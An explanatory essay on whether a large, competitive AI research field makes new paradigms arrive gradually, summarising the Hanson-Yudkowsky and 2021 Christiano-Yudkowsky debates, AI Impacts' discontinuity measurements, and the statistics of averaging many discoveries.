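# Does a Large, Well-Funded Research Field Make AI Breakthroughs Gradual?

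## What the argument claims and what counts as a smooth advance

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has changed its basic methods more than once. For decades, many researchers wrote rules for machines by hand. Since the 2010s, most have relied on deep learning, in which a large network of simple computing units learns from data. A paradigm is a basic approach like these, within which researchers make smaller improvements. Nobody knows whether AI that can do most human work needs another paradigm. If it does, would that paradigm have to arrive suddenly?

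Proponents of the smoothing argument hold that a large, well-funded and competitive field finds valuable ideas early, in weak form, and improves them gradually, so no discovery causes a surprise jump in what machines can do. Critics doubt that funding and the number of researchers determine when deep insights arrive. The dispute is older than today's language models and now extends to reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering.

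### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Valuable goals attract many researchers and much money.
2. In crowded areas most progress comes in small steps.
3. A new approach starts out worse than the old one and attracts investment before it overtakes.
4. Rivals copy quickly, so leads are short.

The conclusion is that a new paradigm shows up as a trend that people can watch, and not as a surprise.

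Each premise rules out one way a paradigm could arrive suddenly. If valuable goals did not attract people, a useful idea could go untried for years until somebody happened on it. If crowded fields advanced in large steps, having many researchers would do little to prevent a single great discovery. If a method did nothing useful until it was complete, it could beat everything else the first time it was used. If rivals copied slowly, one project could build on its own results until it was far ahead. The premises describe how research usually goes, so at most they show that a gradual arrival is probable.

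### Origins of the argument

The idea behind the fourth premise is the oldest. In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list discussion, the economist Robin Hanson considered a single AI that improves itself in isolation and outruns the rest of the world. Hanson observed that ideas move far more easily within one person's head than between people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share, because any one person innovates much more slowly than the whole economy. An AI working alone would need an enormous advantage to make up for this difference in speed, and he saw no reason to think such an advantage likely.

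In late 2008 Hanson debated the question at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, lists further rounds in 2011 and 2014. "Foom" is a nickname for sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anything from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invented many things over decades and each invention gave others a starting point.

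Hanson drew his evidence in the debate from history. He traced farming to a slow accumulation of skill with plants and animals, and industry to networks of specialists that could not form until the economy was large and dense enough. Yudkowsky replied that a record of past growth describes what happened but doesn't explain it or show which inventions sped up later invention. Hanson returned to the subject in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a research group that studies how AI may develop. He said that most innovation is lots of little things, with a few bigger ones now and then, which is the argument's second premise. He added that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work, so even a great idea may take effect slowly.

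The argument took its present form in February 2018, when AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. He added that this system would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full AGI.

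Yudkowsky later answered the essay passage by passage, and the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), records much of Christiano's reasoning on the other premises. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, and he thought past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. On investment, he argued that if a company can raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have justified raising half that sum six months earlier for an AI that would only transform the world, because the reward would have been six months of extraordinary profits.

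This reasoning is somewhat weaker when the paradigm changes. The "slightly worse" system can belong to the old paradigm, but only if the new approach starts out worse than the old one and then overtakes it. If a new method were far better than the old one from the start, neither paradigm would have produced a slightly worse system before it. Christiano's claim therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that new approaches start out weak and that investors notice them while they are still weak.

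### Four meanings of "smooth"

A forecast of smooth progress may mean that the state of the art, the best performance by any existing system on a task, never rises suddenly. It may also mean that the rate of progress never undergoes a lasting change. Some people mean that outsiders will see the advance coming, and others that its economic effects will build up gradually.

The four premises bear most directly on jumps in the state of the art. They give little reason to expect a constant rate of progress, because a better paradigm that takes over gradually may then improve much faster than its predecessor. Whether outsiders see the advance coming depends on whether developers publish weak early versions and whether outsiders look at them. Economic effects depend on laws, customers and minimum standards of quality as well as on research.

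Alexander illustrates the gap between capability and effect with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its makers publish a paper in a third-tier journal. The same rate of growth later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year, and everything in society changes. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021, arguing that an earlier system may contain nearly all the ideas of a later one but have almost none of its impact.

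### How to measure a jump

The size of a jump can only be measured against an earlier trend. AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases of sudden technological progress, which it calls discontinuities. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to express the size of each one in years. The researcher divides the size of the advance by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the time that actually passed. In the group's example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit advance equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

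(800 − 600) ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress at the earlier rate

100 − 5 = a jump of 95 years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classifies jumps of ten to a hundred years of progress as moderate and anything above that as large. The group calls a jump robust when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* estimates that chess programs gained a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007, which is below the threshold for a moderate jump.

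Jumps and changes of slope can occur together. In 1987 a new superconducting material raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain in that period went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. For land speed records, the yearly gain went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour shortly after the first jet-propelled car, but whether the records also contain large jumps depends on how the trend is drawn. They contain no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress when measured against a single straight trend, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years when divided into several straight trends.

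The choice of curve can matter even more than that. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we model the history of ship sizes as exponential growth, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if we model the same history as hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster.

The choice of what to measure can also affect whether an advance looks smooth. Nuclear weapons brought a jump of roughly 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar, on admittedly weak evidence. Across all the trends it studied, measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend. Measures closer to a product's actual purpose, such as the cotton that one person can clean in a day, averaged 0.3. We would expect this difference from the smoothing argument if inventors compete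 hardest over what users want. However, the comparison rests on sixteen trends of the first kind and six of the second, and the researchers picked their cases because they suspected jumps. The trends also cover very different lengths of time, and a longer record has more chances to contain a jump.

The method handles new paradigms oddly in two ways. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, that counts as no jump, because the calculation subtracts the idle years. The first appearance of an ability that no earlier system had to any degree counts as an infinite jump, because progress is measured from zero. AI Impacts treats these first appearances separately because every measure that starts at zero has one, whereas jumps in an existing trend seem to be rare. It also doubts that new technologies often start high on a measure that matters, since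 an important new ability would generally affect some broader existing measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group acknowledges that it may not have examined very broad measures properly.

Ten years is also a high threshold for AI. A one-year lead is valuable in this field, so a jump of three or four years could disrupt many plans even though it would be too small to count as "moderate."

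### An invented example

Suppose an old approach gains two points a year on some test, a new approach starts far behind but gains six, and customers will not pay for any system that scores below 60.

| Year | Old approach | New approach | State of the art | Good enough to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 22 | 40 | No |
| 2 | 42 | 28 | 42 | No |
| 3 | 44 | 34 | 44 | No |
| 4 | 46 | 40 | 46 | No |
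| 5 | 48 | 46 | 48 | No |
| 6 | 50 | 52 | 52 | No |
| 7 | 52 | 58 | 58 | No |
| 8 | 54 | 64 | 64 | Yes |
| 9 | 56 | 70 | 70 | Yes |

The state of the art never jumps far. Between years 6 and 7 it gains six points, which would have taken three years at the earlier rate, so the jump is two years. But the rate of progress triples permanently, starting at the crossover point midway between years 5 and 6, when the new approach first performs as well as the old one. By year 9 the record is 70, which the old trend would not have reached until year 16.

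Whether the year 9 result surprises someone depends on which columns they have been reading. Someone who knew only the results up to year 5 would forecast 56 for year 9. A researcher who had plotted the new approach from the start would correctly forecast 70. Customers see nothing for seven years before a product appears.

The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose the record jumps from 48 in year 5 to 72 in year 6, then goes back to gaining two points a year. That is twelve years of progress in one, or a jump of eleven years, but the slope does not change permanently. If firms then took a decade to adopt the new systems, the economic effect could still be gradual.

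### Takeoff speed and safety planning

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Christiano made the idea testable by predicting that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He was not certain of this, and Alexander reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

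Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff differently, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he put the chance of this taking less than three years at about 50 per cent and less than three months at about 10 per cent, though he warned that the numbers were not robust. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down, because progress could have no jumps and still be alarmingly fast.

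A gradual arrival also doesn't have to be a distant one. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Christiano also expected gradual progress, but he argued that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist.

Gradual progress would give safety planners weaker systems to test and time to involve governments, whereas a sudden arrival would force them to have their methods ready before they could try them on anything comparable. According to AI Impacts, one party would arguably need a large jump to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so the value of preparing for that outcome depends on how likely such a jump is.

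## The 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed in a chatroom in autumn 2021, as part of a longer series of conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, held with people from other organisations. MIRI dates their first session to 14 and 15 September and their last exchanges to between 19 October and 27 November. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists other participants, including Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind and Richard Ngo of OpenAI. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last transcripts came out on 28 February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022).

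The logs are raw. People typed their estimates quickly and sometimes changed them within minutes, so the numbers below are informed guesses.

In MIRI's summary, Christiano thinks we essentially already have the technology for AGI, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and only need to scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI and that the discovery will probably surprise people. The summary ties Christiano a little too closely to current methods, because he said in a later comment that AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, though unlikely to within five. He expected any successor to deep learning to start out worse, in line with the third premise, so he meant the smoothing argument to cover a new paradigm too.

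### Innovation or industry

Christiano described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as a contrast between an "innovation" and an "industry". An innovation is a new device or idea from a few people, and its performance can improve suddenly because hardly anyone has worked on it. An industry consists of many competitors whose small improvements add up to fairly steady progress. Christiano agreed that innovations can improve suddenly, but he thought they do so while they are still too small to matter and turn into industries as they grow.

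Christiano based this on two beliefs. The first is that a new technology usually needs a lot of work before it is useful, so its first version has little effect. The second is that larger returns draw more people, so by the time a technology is worth a great deal, many competitors have already looked for the easy gains. He offered both as claims about what is typical, and guessed that AI would be typical too. He expected it to develop like computers, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to him to expect something like nuclear weapons.

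Christiano thought deep learning was already becoming an industry. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, changed many people's expectations when it was only a prototype. Later advances were bigger but surprised people less, and a new design increasingly gave about the same benefit as a modest increase in model size. He estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and expected that to reach trillions by the time AI became transformative. A surprise breakthrough would then have to outdo the accumulated work of an enormous industry.

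Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total investment went from $100 billion to a trillion in a single year. Even a large field has had little time to find its easy gains if it has just grown tenfold.

Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. He said that world output is smooth because it sums up more small things than almost any other measure, and he expected AI to have little effect on world output until AGI could bypass the ordinary economy. Christiano replied that nobody had handpicked the gradual cases, and that he and others had looked at every example they could find. AI Impacts' collection supports him on this point, since its researchers were looking for jumps.

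Bensinger doubted that such a collection could tell us much about AGI. There may be an algorithm, unlike any in use, that can reason about science as well as a person without vast computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about computer science, and it is hard to see how the history of ship sizes or bridge lengths could bear on it. Cotra answered that the historical record is evidence on a narrower question: how often, when people put a lot of resources into improving a technology, someone finds an idea that improves it greatly in one step. Shulman added that discoveries, in computer science as elsewhere, are numerous enough for the law of large numbers to be a rough guide.

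Cotra's answer makes the record relevant only if many people are already working on the technology that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky doubted that they would be. He thought important inventions often come from just outside the crowded part of a field, where somebody knows something that the main investors have missed. He could imagine AGI coming from the area where everyone was already investing, but he objected to treating that as the default.

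### Nearly all the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky accepted the claim in Christiano's 2018 essay that a slightly worse AI would come before the most powerful one, but denied that the earlier AI's effect would be almost as large. He argued that a system with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before it became critical, the pile was almost critical but produced hardly any power. In such a pile, the neutrons from one round of fission set off the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of each round relative to the one before. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by about 0.2 per cent. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with the lower factor has shrunk to about 1/22,000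 of its starting size, while one with the higher factor has grown about 22,000-fold.

He also gave commercial examples. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. A driverless car that can handle 99 per cent of road situations is worth almost nothing, because nobody can let it drive alone.

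Christiano said he had no strong view about how much of the technology a precursor would contain. He was predicting what earlier systems could do and what they would be worth. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though even a tenfold return would not surprise him much in a case picked because it went well. Yudkowsky offered AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a system that had suddenly become good enough to replace other methods when its predecessor was not. Christiano replied that he didn't know what it was good for or how many people had worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small. Neither man had figures, so the example did little to resolve their disagreement.

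The reactor shows that a small change in design can produce a huge change in output, but not that AI has such a threshold. Yudkowsky expected one because he thought AI might come to improve itself, with each gain helping to produce the next. Cotra helped to work out where he and Christiano differed. Both men agreed that an AI system that would need two years to reach overwhelming ability without human help would come before one that would need only two hours, but they disagreed about how long before.

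Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve each year. At that constant rate, about 13 years would separate the two systems, though he also expected AI to speed up research in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought that systems below some threshold might never succeed, however long they ran. Cotra interpreted Yudkowsky as expecting the first system above the threshold to need only a short time, and Christiano as expecting it to need a long time and its successors to need steadily less. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

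### The Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky thinks inventions often start working suddenly, without earlier versions that work almost as well. His example is the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane. They had built prototypes before it, but those didn't fly.

Christiano replied that others had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as they did so. He thought this was closely connected with why so few people had been working on it. Cotra said that hardly anyone in 1903 was competing over how high a machine could fly, whereas a large travel industry was competing over measures such as cost per mile, which the Flyer did not change. She said that, on Christiano's view, the kind of AI that will transform the world has already had its Wright Flyer moment, and the world did not change at once.

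Yudkowsky thought this treated the Flyer as the climax of a story about travel that nobody at the time could have used to predict it. He also expected the first AGI to act on the world directly, without years of commercial improvement first. The two men could therefore agree on the history of flight and still disagree about AI. The ability to fly appeared suddenly and its economic effects built up slowly, but whether AGI would follow the same pattern depends on how capable its first version is. Bensinger argued that this depends largely on the technology itself, so the weakness of other technologies' first versions is little evidence of how capable the first AGI will be.

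The atomic bomb supports Yudkowsky's case better, because its first version was already devastating. Christiano granted that it was closer than almost anything else in history to what Yudkowsky expected from AI, but he still thought it fell well short. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. He said that if the United States had waited a few more years and spent a few tens of billions more, the bomb would have been a significant but not absurdly large improvement in destruction per dollar.

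Christiano also thought it was no coincidence that the atomic bomb came from a country that spent heavily on weapons. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world and that the Manhattan Project took a large share of its resources. He later corrected this, saying that the country accounted for about 35 per cent of world munitions spending and the project for only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending. The correction weakens his point somewhat, because it means a small part of a very large field produced the most abrupt advance in the field's history.

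Yudkowsky had already remarked that someone could surely draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, for instance by plotting destruction relative to the whole industry's spending. AI Impacts' measure of explosive energy per dollar, which shows no clear jump, comes close to such a graph. It may describe what military planners got for their money, but it leaves out the sudden increase in the damage a single aircraft could do to a city.

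However, Yudkowsky did not base his forecast on the bomb. He said he expected disaster largely because he expected AGI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons and biology. Christiano agreed that this accurately described their disagreement, but complained that Yudkowsky drew no short-term predictions from it.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky relied most on an example from evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the machinery of the human brain, he said, but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If a fairly small change turned an ape brain into one that could eventually design nuclear plants, then small changes to a mind can open up many abilities at once.

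Christiano had answered this in his essay by arguing that natural selection was not optimizing for the ability to build things, and that features nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he argued that usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason AI might differ from evolution but doesn't show what path AI will take.

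In the September sessions Christiano went further and questioned whether the human case involved a special new design. He thought humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having larger brains and more of the changes already under way among primates. Chimpanzees are exceptionally clever compared with other animals, so whatever made humans unusual was probably already at work in the ancestors we share with them. He guessed that extrapolating from how brain size affects ability among humans would put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average. Yudkowsky found the comparison blatantly wrong. He argued that the brain's design must matter, because elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours and have not taken over the world.

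Christiano replied that elephants need large brains to run large bodies, and that his view did not imply that any big brain would be generally intelligent. Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued that brain design improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, without placing that improvement specifically between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans in the way it required one earlier. He was most confident that human ancestors had a brain design that gained more from extra size than a dinosaur's did.

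This makes the example somewhat less helpful to Yudkowsky. If the important design changes came early and growth in size accounted for much of the rest, evolution looks more like the long scaling-up that Christiano expected. Cotra suggested this the next day. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer didn't need a new kind of steel to be a sudden event, meaning that familiar materials can still produce an abrupt result.

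### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Christiano and Yudkowsky had measurements to draw on when they argued about the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which the two men often called AlphaZero, learned entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger. Yudkowsky considered these programs a clear break in the trend.

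Christiano began with the first AlphaGo. Go players measure differences in skill in "stones", the number of extra stones a weaker player receives at the start of a game. By his account, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached the level of a strong amateur by 2012. About four years later, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from DeepMind's use of more computing power during play. This put AlphaGo roughly on the old trend.

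Christiano estimated that AlphaZero gained about eight more stones and guessed at first that it was five or six years ahead of schedule. He then redid the estimate in Elo, a rating system in which a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. AlphaZero was rated about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and programs had previously been gaining about 200 points a year.

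3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress at the earlier rate

16 − 5 years that actually passed = 11 years ahead of trend

He subtracted at least two years to account for faster hardware during play, and noted that games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences at the top. This brought him to seven to nine years. His final estimate was about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five. AI Impacts classifies jumps as moderate starting at ten years.

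Yudkowsky distrusted measuring Go strength in stones. He worried that someone had found a scale in hindsight that made the result seem predictable, and going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Christiano's switch to Elo also made the jump larger, so his choice of scale had not favored his view.

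Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about why the jump in Go had happened. Christiano attributed it to the small size of the field. Very few people had been trying to build better Go programs, and a single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, one of the leading ones. He would expect a jump of several years when the state of the art passes from an individual to a large laboratory. He saw a long slog with no big jumps in translation, driverless cars and image recognition, where many more people worked.

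Yudkowsky found this explanation too easy. Other companies were investing billions in better software at the time, so AlphaGo came from a crowded field if we define the field broadly enough. The field looks uncrowded only once we know that what mattered was a team of about fifteen people with Google's chips, working on a system just like AlphaGo. Someone could give the same explanation after any surprise, including the arrival of AGI. Yudkowsky also did not remember anyone in AI announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to beat the best Go players. Forecasters with good records gave AlphaGo only a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he admitted that he hadn't disagreed with them.

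People can check Christiano's explanation, because anyone could have counted the programmers working on Go in 2014. It would be wrong if jumps of this size were equally common in fields where thousands of people were competing. But progress in Go was not smooth, even though the software industry was large and the number of deep learning researchers was growing. Chess might have been a better test, because people had put much more effort into it. Christiano posted a list of chess ratings by year, but it ended with the first programs to use neural networks, so he could not tell how much those programs had changed the trend.

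### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky gave another example, a new program called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, far less than earlier programs needed. It built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses the predictions to plan its moves. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, simply falsified Christiano's view, because it was a large gain in what he considered one of the most promising lines of research towards AGI, and one he believed DeepMind had worked hard on.

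EfficientZero's average score was about 2.7 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky thought scores were the wrong measure of the gain. He wanted to know its sample efficiency, meaning how much less practice it needed to reach a given level. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the comparable version of MuZero would need about four times as much practice. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher.

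Christiano compared the fourfold gain with the progress of earlier years. He guessed that MuZero had been twice as efficient as the best method of a year before, which had been perhaps four times as efficient as its predecessor. Gains of four, two and four times in successive years did not look to him like a break in the trend. Looking game by game, he judged that the new program had made significant and faster-than-trend progress on about eight of 27 games.

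He then found that MuZero had never held the record on this task. The record belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group. SPR predicted the games in a more sophisticated way but, unlike MuZero, did not plan ahead. EfficientZero combined the two approaches and added some other techniques. Christiano thought that combining the two approaches alone would have beaten the record by a good margin, and that an academic in the area would probably have predicted this if asked.

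He also described what would have counted against his view. If DeepMind had put as much effort into this task in 2020 as the new team did and had failed to make significant progress, he would have given another project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making a big advance. Its success would then have been evidence against his view, though not a refutation. He would also have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial for making robots work, because much larger and better-funded teams were already working on that problem.

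Ngo pressed Christiano on DeepMind's priorities. If DeepMind saw games and sample efficiency as steps towards AGI, its neglect of this task counted against the idea that people work hard on whatever leads to AGI. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that DeepMind found this version of the problem uninteresting, since learning a game in two hours has little economic use. Beth Barnes, another participant, said that the approach seemed very obvious, that people had been discussing it since about 2018, and that she was confused about why DeepMind hadn't tried it. Her remark suggests that a well-funded lab can leave a known idea untried for years.

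Yudkowsky likewise argued that if nobody had pushed hard beyond MuZero for two years, the work that finally leads to AGI might also be something people had neglected since an earlier prototype. He added that if EfficientZero didn't count because the task was unprofitable, smooth progress on other unprofitable tasks shouldn't count in Christiano's favour either. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, that EfficientZero was itself quite gradual compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky described, and that he would prefer to make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky's objection about unprofitable tasks has force, since many of the benchmarks that researchers plot earn nobody any money.

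Earlier in the exchange, Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano's whole view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research rather than from an approach that had been less profitable than its rivals a few months earlier. Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that, though the method would not have to be the most profitable one. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021, and a single counterexample even fairly close to that scale would seriously challenge his view.

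### How confident each side was

In the comments under one of the transcripts, a reader objected to the confidence of Christiano's predictions. Christiano replied that he saw about a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. He gave perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined, and similar chances to several other strange futures, such as one in which growth never takes off.

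Christiano had chosen his definition to describe an acceleration faster than any in history. Another commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two such accelerations, both from around the time farming began, in one set of historical estimates. Christiano accepted the correction, though he was sceptical of the figures.

Yudkowsky gave no matching probability for a gradual takeoff. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until AGI suddenly ended it, but he allowed for a wide range of steps leading up to that. Cotra recalled him saying that the rise from below human ability to far above it could take a couple of years if it resembled the scaling-up of AlphaGo, and Yudkowsky agreed. Christiano considered about the same length likely, so they did not clearly differ even on how long the final rise would take. When they looked for bets on events before then, both tended to start from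 the same existing trends.

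## Averaging over many discoveries, and the large ones that resist it

The second premise of the smoothing argument is that crowded fields make most of their progress in small steps. Shulman's appeal to the law of large numbers in the 2021 debate gives a statistical reason to believe this. The law says that an average over many independent events is more predictable than any single event. An insurance company can't predict which houses will burn down next year, but it can predict fairly accurately how many will. Shulman said that thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and that the ideas they have found so far are spread out enough, rather than concentrated in a few large ones, for the law to be a good first approximation.

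Shulman expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems helped to improve AI. But he thought a secret algorithm that caused an unprecedented jump, without weaker predecessors, would be a separate and extremely unlikely event. He thought anyone predicting both at once should consider that much less likely than the acceleration alone.

A commenter under one of the transcripts turned the idea into a model with two parameters: lumpiness, or how much of total progress comes from a few large discoveries instead of many small ones, and the total effort people spend looking for discoveries. The commenter thought that, all else equal, more effort makes progress smoother, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. But the commenter left the values of both parameters open, and the available discoveries could be so lumpy that AI would advance unevenly even with tens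 of trillions of dollars behind it.

### How averaging works

Suppose discoveries arrive at random, none makes another more likely, and all are the same size. A field that averages four a year will have some years with two and others with six. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, equals the square root of the average number of discoveries per year.

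4 discoveries a year: √4 = 2, and 2 ÷ 4 = 50 per cent

400 discoveries a year: √400 = 20, and 20 ÷ 400 = 5 per cent

The larger field deviates more in absolute terms, by 20 discoveries instead of two. But its total is a hundred times larger and its deviation only ten times larger, so its progress is ten times steadier relative to its size. Halving a field's relative variation takes four times as many discoveries.

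Averaging also works when discoveries differ in size. If the standard deviation of their sizes is about equal to their average size, the relative variation in yearly progress is 71 per cent at four discoveries a year and 7 per cent at 400. Both figures are higher than they would be if all discoveries were the same size, but the variation still falls tenfold.

The result changes when a few discoveries are far larger than the rest. Many quantities of this sort follow a power law. Under a power law, discoveries become rarer by a fixed ratio with each tenfold increase in size, and that ratio depends on a number called the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, discoveries above any given size are about 32 times as common as those above ten times that size, because 10 to the power 1.5 is about 32. With an exponent of 1, they are only ten times as common.

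At an exponent of 1.5, discoveries have a finite average size, but their standard deviation is infinite because ever larger ones keep turning up. We therefore need another measure of variation, such as the range of yearly progress that contains the middle half of all years. When there are many discoveries, this range grows with their number raised to the power of one divided by the exponent, while total progress grows with the number itself.

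Growth in the range: 100 to the power (1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 21.5 times

Growth in total progress: 100 times

Fall in relative variation: 100 ÷ 21.5 ≈ 4.6 times

So a hundred times as many discoveries make progress less than five times as steady, because the largest discovery also tends to be larger when there are more of them. If the smallest discovery has size 1, the average size at this exponent is 3. Among four discoveries, we would expect about one to be larger than 2.5, which is about 21 per cent of the expected total of 12. Among 400, we would expect about one to be larger than 54, which is 4.5 per cent of the expected total of 1,200. If all discoveries were equal, each one's share would have fallen from 25 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

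| Sizes of discoveries | Fall in relative variation with 100 times as many |
|---|---|
| All equal | 10 times |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| Power law, exponent 1.2 | 2.2 times |
| Power law, exponent below 1 | None |

If the exponent is below 1, discoveries have no finite average size. The largest one makes up about the same share of the total however many there are, so averaging over more of them doesn't reduce the variation. If the exponent is exactly 1, the variation still falls as discoveries are added, but more and more slowly.

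Discoveries can't be infinitely large, so the square-root rule applies again once a field makes enough of them that several are close to the largest possible size. But that could take far more discoveries than any field produces, and the participants in the 2021 discussion didn't estimate the exponent for AI. The reader who had objected to Christiano's confidence thought that the impact of discoveries follows this kind of uneven distribution, so that even correct averaging leaves a fair amount of jumpiness. The reader gave the Manhattan Project as an example.

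A large discovery is also more likely than a small one to carry the field past a particular milestone. Suppose 90 discoveries each raise a score by one point, and one raises it by ten. The large one makes up about 1 per cent of the discoveries but covers 10 of the 100 points, so it has a 10 per cent chance of crossing a milestone placed at random. Shulman said that people are disproportionately likely to cross a given milestone during an unusually large advance, such as the move of neural networks onto graphics chips around the time of AlexNet, but he still thought they would cross most milestones in other ways.

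### Faster, but not smoother

The same reader raised a more basic objection. More researchers would clearly make AI progress faster, but not obviously more continuous. A larger field may find a great idea sooner, but the idea is just as great.

Suppose that a subject contains 100 small discoveries worth one point each and one large discovery worth 30. A small field takes 50 years to find the small discoveries and a large field takes five, so the small field gains two points in an ordinary year and the large field gains 20. In both fields, the large discovery adds 30 points at once.

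Small field: 30 ÷ 2 = 15 years of ordinary progress

Large field: 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 years of ordinary progress

The jump is ten times smaller in the large field when measured in years, but the same size in points. Years are the right unit for judging how far the discoverer has pulled ahead of rivals, since rivals in the large field will need only 18 months of ordinary work to make up the difference. The smaller figure in years is less reassuring for someone who has to adapt to the new systems. If a government needs two years to pass a law, the record rises by 34 points in the small field and 70 in the large one from the moment of the discovery until the law is ready.

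The reader also suspected that the argument reverses cause and effect. A field with many small, valuable improvements to make attracts many people, because the work pays and doesn't require extraordinary talent, while a field with a few large ones stays small because most people would have nothing to do. Crowded fields would then advance smoothly even if crowding had no smoothing effect. On this view, the number of people working on AI indicates what kind of progress is available now, but it is only weak evidence that no great discovery lies ahead.

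Comparisons between crowded and empty fields can't settle this, because both explanations predict that crowded fields will look smoother. Christiano attributes the jump in Go to how few people were working on it, but perhaps few people worked on Go programs because few small improvements were available. A better test would follow one field whose funding rose for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

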